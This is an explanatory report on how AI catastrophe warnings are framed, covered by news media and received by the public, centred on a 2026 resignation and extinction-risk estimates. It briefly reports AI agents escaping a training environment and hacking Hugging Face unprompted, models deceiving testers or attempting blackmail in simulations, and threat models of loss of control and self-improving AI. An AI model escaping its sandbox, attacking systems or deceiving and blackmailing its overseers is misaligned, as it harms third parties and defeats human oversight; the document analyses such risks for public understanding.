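# Warnings of AI catastrophe in public debate and the evidence behind them

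## Catastrophist, optimist and sceptical framings of AI

Public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) centres largely on forecasts. Some researchers, executives and writers warn of disaster, such as human extinction, the loss of human control or economic collapse. Others expect medical cures and economic growth, and fear that caution will delay them. Still others think both sides overrate the technology, or that talk of the far future distracts from harm AI already causes.

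In communication research, a framing is a way of presenting an issue. A catastrophist framing of AI centres on a large, often irreversible disaster. A techno-optimist framing centres on the benefits and presents delay as the main danger. People who use a sceptical framing hold that others overstate AI's power or its extreme risks, and they often give more weight to present harms. Calling a warning catastrophist describes only how it presents the future, and the warning may still be true.

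### What framing is

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) says that communicators frame a subject when they select some of its aspects and make them prominent, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters during the Cold War presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, the rebels' atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy. Omissions matter as much. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American reporters presented a choice between immediate war and sanctions with war probably later. They rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so that option won few supporters.

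Entman also drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When it was described as one under which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. The two descriptions were arithmetically identical, whereas rival accounts of AI differ in more than wording because each camp adds its own forecast to the facts it selects.

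### One fact in four accounts

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI. In September 2026 the American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published estimates of how much in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a human supervised. Claude did not work fully on its own in any of the areas measured. These are Anthropic's estimates about itself, based on its own work records, including Slack messages. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's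 models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's help. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Catastrophists focus on where AI development is heading, which they see as toward recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI, which in turn builds still better AI. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The result would be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Catastrophists fear that it would also be misaligned, meaning it would pursue aims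 its developers or users did not intend.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave METR's estimate a catastrophist reading. He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away and that he expected it to kill everyone, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong. In the catastrophist framing, the companies racing one another are to blame, and the remedy is to slow down or stop. Its best-known proponents include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued the case for two decades, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

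Techno-optimists can start from the same figures and see cheaper, faster science. They argue that if AI helps find a cure sooner, every month of delay means more deaths. Africanews's 2026 guide to the camps, *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence*, names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as leading optimists. The optimists want to build AI faster under few rules. They oppose regulators and a "cult" of doomsayers, whom they accuse of fronting for companies that want rules to crush smaller rivals.

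Optimists need not expect an intelligence explosion, however. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

Sceptics fall into two groups with little in common. Those who stress present harms tend to read the companies' announcements as salesmanship. In June 2026, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's new code. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that this made the technology helpful but was not "a great leap". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction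 from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), argues that inflated claims cause some of the harm, because they encourage armies and hospitals to use systems that are not ready. These sceptics want controls on what companies and governments are doing with AI now.

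The other branch expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. Its leading advocate is the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, co-author with Sayash Kapoor of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Responding to Anthropic's 26%, Narayanan argued that people were confusing delegating a task with automating it, and automating tasks with automating the whole process. Neither kind of automation, he argued, guarantees faster progress, let alone an explosion. He pointed to software firms where AI already writes nearly all the code. They ship products moderately faster and still need engineers, and the gain to users remains unclear. He expects humans to keep the work that nobody can specify precisely, and that work to limit the pace.

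Anthropic's June post, *When AI builds itself*, answers this kind of objection by arguing that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if people still choose the direction, the post argues, each of them can steer far more research than before. Both sides therefore accept that a human bottleneck exists, but they disagree about how much it limits progress.

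Sceptics in this branch mainly fault people who misread charts. They usually recommend adaptation, with enough points of human oversight left in place, but Narayanan would also have governments regulate fully closed loops of self-improvement, which many catastrophists would welcome. He told Mounk "we're not AI skeptics" in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. This section groups him with the sceptics only because he thinks others exaggerate how soon the extreme outcomes could come.

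### Where the camps disagree

Framings are easier to classify than people, because one person can use several. The Africanews guide lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the "doomers". Yet Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and listed the dangers a paragraph later. In January he had told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both a belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, called that use of the word a slur in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

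Such mixtures may be unusual. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed some 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts, and held 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. Interviewees who engaged with moral questions tended to stress either benefits or risks, seldom both. The interviewees were found through LinkedIn events, so they may not be typical even of AI professionals. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that a warning can lose its remedy as it spreads, so that "superintelligence is coming, so regulate" becomes "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. They cite Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, who has said Yudkowsky's warnings played a critical part in the decision to found it.

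In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises, and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. On existential risk, opposing speakers disagreed about forecasts and causes, but rarely about current facts.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the present state of AI, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up with each new threat, much as spam filters did, and expects advances to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argues that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. The study covers the guests of one podcast,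 and in 76% of cases the models had to supply at least one premise the speaker left unstated. If the finding holds beyond this podcast, new facts about today's systems will settle the dispute only where they bear on such forecasts and causal claims.

### Which disaster?

People use "doom" for quite different events, the plainest of which is human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI within the decade above 10%, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*. Such an estimate is called a p(doom), but the term covers any existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

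Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop them. It could lead to extinction, or only to expensive damage that engineers repair. Mass-casualty misuse can happen even when an AI system does what its user asks, such as helping a terrorist with a pathogen. Solving misalignment completely would not remove this danger.

Economic collapse means lost work and income. Quartz reported that Amodei's January essay listed labour upheaval and concentrated wealth alongside bioterror and autocracy. Gradual social decay, which has no clear starting point, covers surveillance, misinformation, personalised manipulation, and companionship with machines in place of people. Koçak and colleagues found that definitions and values played a larger part in arguments about relationships than in other arguments, for example over whether relief from loneliness counts when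 the friend is artificial.

Evidence for one of these disasters may be irrelevant to another. For example, a test in which a model deceives its supervisors is relevant to the case for loss of control but not to questions about wages.

### From Bostrom to the autumn of 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument about superintelligence to a wide readership. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made it a matter of general interest, and two open letters followed in 2023. In March, the physicist Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it. In Entman's terms, the March letter contained a remedy, while the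 May statement named a problem and a priority but no policy.

Amodei believes "doomerism" peaked in 2023 and 2024 and that attention then swung towards opportunity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, became a bestseller (Singal, *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*).

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The wide public argument began in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei, days later, called for a slower pace. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax". Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei, while others suspected a marketing ploy before a share sale or thought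 the proposal far too weak. Alberto describes these reactions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In October the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the psychologist Steven Pinker's doubts about superintelligence in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker (2026) answered in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay that separates AI safety from "AI doom".

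### Four questions for any forecast

Since the camps differ mainly over what will happen and why, the useful tests are tests of forecasts. Four apply to catastrophists, optimists and sceptics alike:

1. What exactly does the forecaster predict, and by when?
2. Would the evidence look different if the claim were false?
3. What observation would count against it?
4. Can anyone score the forecaster's record?

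Amodei's September essay can be used to test these framings. He warned that within six to 12 months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could build persistent botnets, or networks of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This warning includes a timeframe, a mechanism and a scale. Business Today reported a much bigger claim, that agents could take over the internet within six months, so readers need to establish the exact wording before judging the warning.

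Amodei pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, which shows that agents can attack targets nobody gave them. But it only partly supports the forecast of a larger disaster, because moderately skilled agents that were carelessly isolated could cause the same incident even if that disaster never comes.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. A year without the botnets would count against a prediction that they will appear, but less against a claim that they could, especially if companies had taken precautions in the meantime. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) acknowledges that a discontinuity would upset his own view, which holds "unless and until" one occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement, but he gives no date for it.

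Measuring forecasters' accuracy requires many predictions with known outcomes. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, earned that record mostly on short-term events, and nobody has a record on human extinction. Forecasters can instead estimate how often something happens from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, but they disagree about which cases resemble superintelligence. Much of the doubt is therefore epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than chance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

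A forecast can do badly on all four questions and still matter to a government, because under the precautionary principle a lack of full proof is no reason to delay measures against serious harm.

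## How the news media carry warnings of catastrophe

Many people believe that AI journalism is full of doom. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that the prospect of catastrophe has become a prominent part of how AI appears in public, and cites six headlines as examples, including a warning that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. Hand-picked headlines cannot show how common such stories are. To measure that, researchers use content analysis, in which they select articles by a fixed rule and label each one against written definitions.

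### How much of the coverage is about doom

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied the American dailies The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022 and found 208 articles in which AI was a central topic. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, and their agreement generally exceeded 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

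Benefits dominated 46% of the articles and costs 37%. Benefits led in 58% of the Journal's articles but only 29% of the Post's. The most common complaint, in 53% of all articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Five articles mentioned fear of mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The closest category in the coding scheme, "unforeseen risk, or run-away train", covered 9%, but it also includes risks other than extinction. The word "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and writers who used it were usually criticising it as hype. Vicsek and colleagues call doom a very minor part of the coverage, even in the Post.

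That year, however, fell in a lull between a 2019 peak in the three papers' AI coverage and a surge in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues report that some studies of the period after ChatGPT found more emphasis on risk than before, while another found that positive coverage still dominated.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on 42,853 English-language articles on AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, found reported harms in 16,312 of the articles and summarised those harms. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest into the same categories.

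Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 of the 16,312 articles (7.24%), or just under 3% of everything the team had collected. This category included human extinction, misalignment, and loss of control leading to war. Societal risks, chiefly economic harm and deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination, in 32.9%. Outlets rated as right-biased mentioned existential risk more often than those rated as left-biased (9.1% against 6.8%).

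GPT-4o was mediocre overall at labelling articles, so Allaham and colleagues kept only the categories, including existential risk, in which it had caught at least 70% of the cases that humans had labelled. Even if the model missed three in ten articles mentioning existential risk and wrongly added none, the true share would be only about 10%. The method counts an article with one sentence about extinction the same as an article entirely about it, so the share with a catastrophist framing must be smaller. But paywalls and dead links kept the team from reading about three-quarters of the articles it had selected, and nobody knows whether the missing ones were gloomier.

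The same researchers' second count shows how much the results depend on the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the harms reported in 12,385 articles, from six countries and the same period, into the seven categories of a risk list compiled at MIT. Extinction has no category of its own. It falls under "AI system safety, failures & limitations", which appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. That category also includes chatbots with weak safeguards, so the figure doesn't measure coverage of extinction alone. Left-biased American outlets tended to write about such chatbots under this heading, while right-biased outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control.

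Right-biased outlets supplied only about 460 of the American articles, and extinction was not their main worry either. Their most common category was misuse (43.1% of articles), which included fears that the government would make AI "woke". *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026), a discourse analysis of Fox News since the release of ChatGPT, found that Fox presents AI risk mainly as a Chinese threat, as ideological overreach by the left, and as something for individuals to deal with themselves. Discourse analysis does not measure how often themes appear, but these themes fit the six-country figures.

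*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) cites an earlier study by Nguyen, which found that 47% of news articles centred on AI from 2010 to 2022 explicitly addressed risks. Nguyen's four categories of risk were cybercrime and cyberwar, false information, surveillance, and biased data.

News stories can also evoke catastrophe through comparisons. João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen examined The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. All three commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Magalhães and Smit call the prevailing outlook "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will change everything but nobody knows how. Magalhães criticises reporters for treating AI as unavoidable, not for being too gloomy. He thinks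 this served the technology companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people who want to resist AI.

Measured by volume, the press was not full of doom in the years up to October 2024, when the latest of these counts ends. Warnings of doom may still have been prominent, since a single story can reach more people than a thousand others, and the press may have become full of them since. On 21 September 2026 the technology journalist Carl Franzen wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that anyone reading recent headlines could be forgiven for thinking AI was about to wipe out the human species (Franzen, 2026). He was arguing against that view, and his remark is an impression, but it describes a month unlike any in the samples.

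### The resignation and the 10%

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

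The researcher who quit Anthropic made a narrower complaint than many summaries suggest. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he did not call it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but that he expected a company under such pressure to cut corners.

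Within a day Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In a second post he wrote that the risk from present models was low, but that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he thought was happening faster than expected.

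Coxon's thread passed 100 million views in about 24 hours. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so the figure overstates how many people read it. By the next day Coxon had spoken to NBC, CNN and Fox News, according to Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026). On NBC he said that current models posed no significant risk and that he was extrapolating a year ahead. He added that some people found six months plausible and that it might take two or three years. On CNN he said that the worst today's models could do was hack something.

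He also described to CNN how AI could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems unprompted. If later models kept that independence and grew much more capable, he argued, they could attack critical infrastructure or build biological weapons, acting in the physical world through laboratory robots or by sending emails. On Fox he said that people know how to control nuclear weapons but not yet AI, and Fox put that comparison in its headline. Magalhães and Smit had found the same analogy in all three newspapers they studied.

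On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". The story even reached celebrity news, where TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) told readers they did not have to worry about AI wiping out the world "yet". The OECD, an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents and hazards from the news. It logged the episode in *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), although the event was a resignation and no AI system had done anything. Anyone who uses the number of entries in such a database to measure danger is therefore partly counting warnings.

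Earlier warnings had spread far less. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading laboratories since 2023. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing development. Fortune cited Hubinger's reply as one difference this time, because a senior researcher still at the company had publicly agreed. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gave more weight to the timing. In his view, fear sells, and an ordinary resignation had come when alarm could spread easily.

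Coxon also had some organised help. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon said he made the decision alone, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, and that researchers at nonprofits that had long warned of catastrophe quickly amplified his statements. All of these factors were present at once, so this one case cannot show which mattered most.

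### What the reports offered as evidence

Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence is good testimony, because he was describing his own field of work and the admission did his employer no obvious favour. His 10% figure is a different kind of claim, because it also depends on how soon superintelligence arrives, whether it would be misaligned and whether anyone could stop it. A safety researcher has inside knowledge of only part of that.

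CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gave no reasoning for the number. It placed the quotation alongside the July break-in at Hugging Face, hacks that Anthropic and Meta had since acknowledged, and a call for extreme caution by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* added experiments in which Anthropic's models had deceived their testers or attempted blackmail in simulations, and explained that such tests do not demonstrate an immediate threat of extinction. This context makes it more believable that AI agents can escape their constraints, but it gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 10% to one of 1% or 50%.

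Other coverage supported the number by citing other people's estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Hinton had estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, that Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%, and that Dario Amodei saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase covers more than extinction, so the figures are not all estimates of the same event. They do show that Hubinger's opinion was not unusual among leading figures in the industry, which was news to most of the public. The newsletter Big Technology dismissed all such percentages as guesswork that looks mathematical because it is expressed as a number, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) conceded that no one can accurately guess the odds.

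Coxon rejected the label of whistleblower, saying that he was only repeating in public what AI researchers discuss among themselves, not exposing secrets. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that he had not answered the most essential question of what people are supposed to do about the danger. On Fox, Coxon had named international cooperation as the only way out.

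The most important omission was Hubinger's second post, which said that present risk was low. CBS News left it out, though it may have published its story before he posted it. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* gave the statement beside the 10% figure, and PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) and the British radio station Gaydio also included it. These outlets put the caveat in the text of their articles. The headlines in PinkNews, Outlook India and Financial Express all mentioned AI killing all humans, and none included the caveat.

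The warning is a forecast about AI systems that do not exist yet, so today's incidents are indirect evidence for it. Without that caveat, a reader may suppose that the chatbot on their phone has a one-in-ten chance of killing them. The caveat is not very reassuring, since Hubinger thought those systems were coming sooner than expected, but with it readers know to look for evidence of how fast AI is improving itself and whether methods of control are keeping up.

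Some coverage also blurred dates and attributions. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, or about 2030, without giving a probability. Hubinger did give one, for a period running to 2036, but Axios described three Anthropic researchers, including these two, as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Although Hubinger had called the estimate personal, the writer Cal Newport titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. Financial Express, by contrast, reported that Anthropic had not adopted the figure.

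By November at least one outlet was examining the evidence more closely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted several alarming forecasts, then noted that even most people who fear extreme risks expect them in a few years, not a few months. It also looked at the main new evidence, METR's partly redacted report on Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. METR has such access only as long as Anthropic allows it. One sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is deeply worried herself, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

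### Marketing, distraction or sincere alarm?

Axios reported that Anthropic was weeks away from a first public sale of shares that could value it at $2 trillion, and that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". On this view, warning that a product might end the world suggests that it is extraordinarily powerful, and so worth buying or investing in.

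Some AI enthusiasts see Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot to win global regulations that favour the biggest companies. Anthropic had already invited that suspicion in June, when it called for the world to have the option of pausing frontier development. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggested that any market leader would want its competitors to stop catching up, but judged Anthropic's leaders sincere because they had worried about uncontrolled AI for years.

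Big Technology replied that the warnings were terrible marketing. AI was already unpopular in the United States, and politicians had seized on the posts to call for hearings and pauses, which could slow the building of data centres just when the companies had to grow fast to justify their valuations. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible, which suggests that he does not think they help sales either.

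Coxon had less to gain than most. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He therefore no longer profits if the company's value rises, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Big Technology also notes that speaking out can lead to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups. None of this shows what Hubinger, who stayed, or the executives had to gain.

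The reply is a strong argument against the idea that these posts were a sales campaign, but a weaker one against the suspicion about regulation, because a rule that hurts a whole industry can still hurt small companies more than large ones. The reply also depends on inferring intentions from consequences, and a marketing plan can fail. Its best support is the long record of similar warnings. Bostrom's book appeared in 2014 and Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers in 2023, well before Anthropic had shares to sell to the public.

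Two of the best-known critics make arguments that do not depend on anyone lying. Lennard sets aside what the executives believe. She supports her charge of distraction by pointing out that their warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She also argues that the people who profit from AI are likely to profit from investment in AI safety too, although she acknowledges that AI stocks had fallen during the scare.

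In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues more broadly that the AI industry has spent many years setting the terms of debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and by presenting its founders as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. He thinks the founders now seem to believe the story themselves. He faults reporters for assuming that the people who build the technology must know best, and so hardly asking where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from.

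Ball is right that much of the September coverage relied on the speakers' positions, but his claim that the industry imposed the extinction story fits less well with the content analyses. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample from 2021 and 2022, 71% of the articles that quoted only people invested in the AI product under discussion were mainly about benefits, compared with 12% of the articles that quoted no such people. This does not refute Ball, because the sample predates ChatGPT and the articles quoting only invested people were mostly about existing products. But he would need to show when and how the pattern changed.

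To settle whether the warnings are marketing, an investigator would need evidence that would look different if they were sincere. Private messages are the best candidate. Coxon says that executives are more frightened in private than in public, and that engineers at Anthropic soberly discuss whether next year's AI could produce a virus that kills everyone. Emails or chat logs obtained by a court or regulator could confirm or refute this. If they showed no such fear, or showed that communications staff had planned Hubinger's post around the share sale, the charge of marketing would be close to proved. Conduct that hurts a company's business is also evidence, because a company that delays a profitable model, or supports rules that bind it more tightly than its rivals, is behaving as if it believes its own warnings.

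Such evidence would still not settle whether the warnings are true, because neither a sales motive nor sincere fear determines whether a speaker is right about the danger. Motive matters mainly when outsiders have to take the speaker's word, as they do when a company withholds the data.

The charge of distraction is about the effect of the warnings, so it needs a different test. Experiments can measure whether individual readers lose interest in present harms, and content analysis can measure whether newspapers do. Up to October 2024, societal risks appeared in seven times as many articles as existential ones, so newspapers evidently had not lost interest. If Lennard is right about September 2026, coverage of data centres, surveillance and AI weapons should have shrunk as coverage of extinction grew. Counting articles from before and after 8 September would show whether it did.

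## What the warnings do to the people who hear them

Critics argued before the alarm of September 2026 that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

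The charge can mean that readers stop worrying about present harms, or that institutions stop spending time and money on them.

### Fear of extinction and concern about present harms

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments to test whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract readers from AI's immediate harms. They recruited 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

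Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about AI's present harms, and one about AI's benefits. A fourth group, the control, read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

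The headlines about extinction did make people take extinction more seriously. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of present harms. They mostly raised them slightly:

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms | February | May | June |
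|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some effects by chance, so they corrected for it. After the correction, only the February rise of 0.18 in the table remained statistically significant. The May drop of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off, with an adjusted P value of 0.051.

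Only that drop supports the distraction hypothesis, and the June experiment did not reproduce it. The June figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a large drop among Americans is unlikely. However, half of the May participants were British, and the May participants rated one statement about each kind of risk, whereas the June participants rated all of them. Either difference might explain the conflicting results. The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

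Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They thought both would have about the same impact if they happened, though extinction would be far worse than biased software. Some participants may have had something milder than extinction in mind, or may not have thought the question through.

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least in the minutes after reading. They provide little evidence about institutions. A participant can give every risk a high rating, but a legislature that spends a day on superintelligence cannot spend the same day on discriminatory hiring software. Funders have limited money, and a researcher who moves into one field usually leaves another. Finding out whether warnings divert these resources would require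 comparing grants, careers and hearing agendas from before and after the warnings spread. Emma Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Even a clear shift in resources would not by itself show that the warnings caused it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and asks whether talk of existential risk caused each supposed effect. For example, critics say such talk feeds hype and investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made more people afraid. The paper accepts that a warning could distract if it were very abstract, concerned only systems that do not exist yet, and explicitly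 played down current harms. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines left out present harms but did not explicitly play them down.

### How far the warnings change opinion

An hour of argument might affect people more than five headlines do. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

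*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. People chose from seven probability bands, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

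The median overstates the change. Using the midpoint of each band, Kestin and Soares found that the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. Those who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none went up and two went down, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

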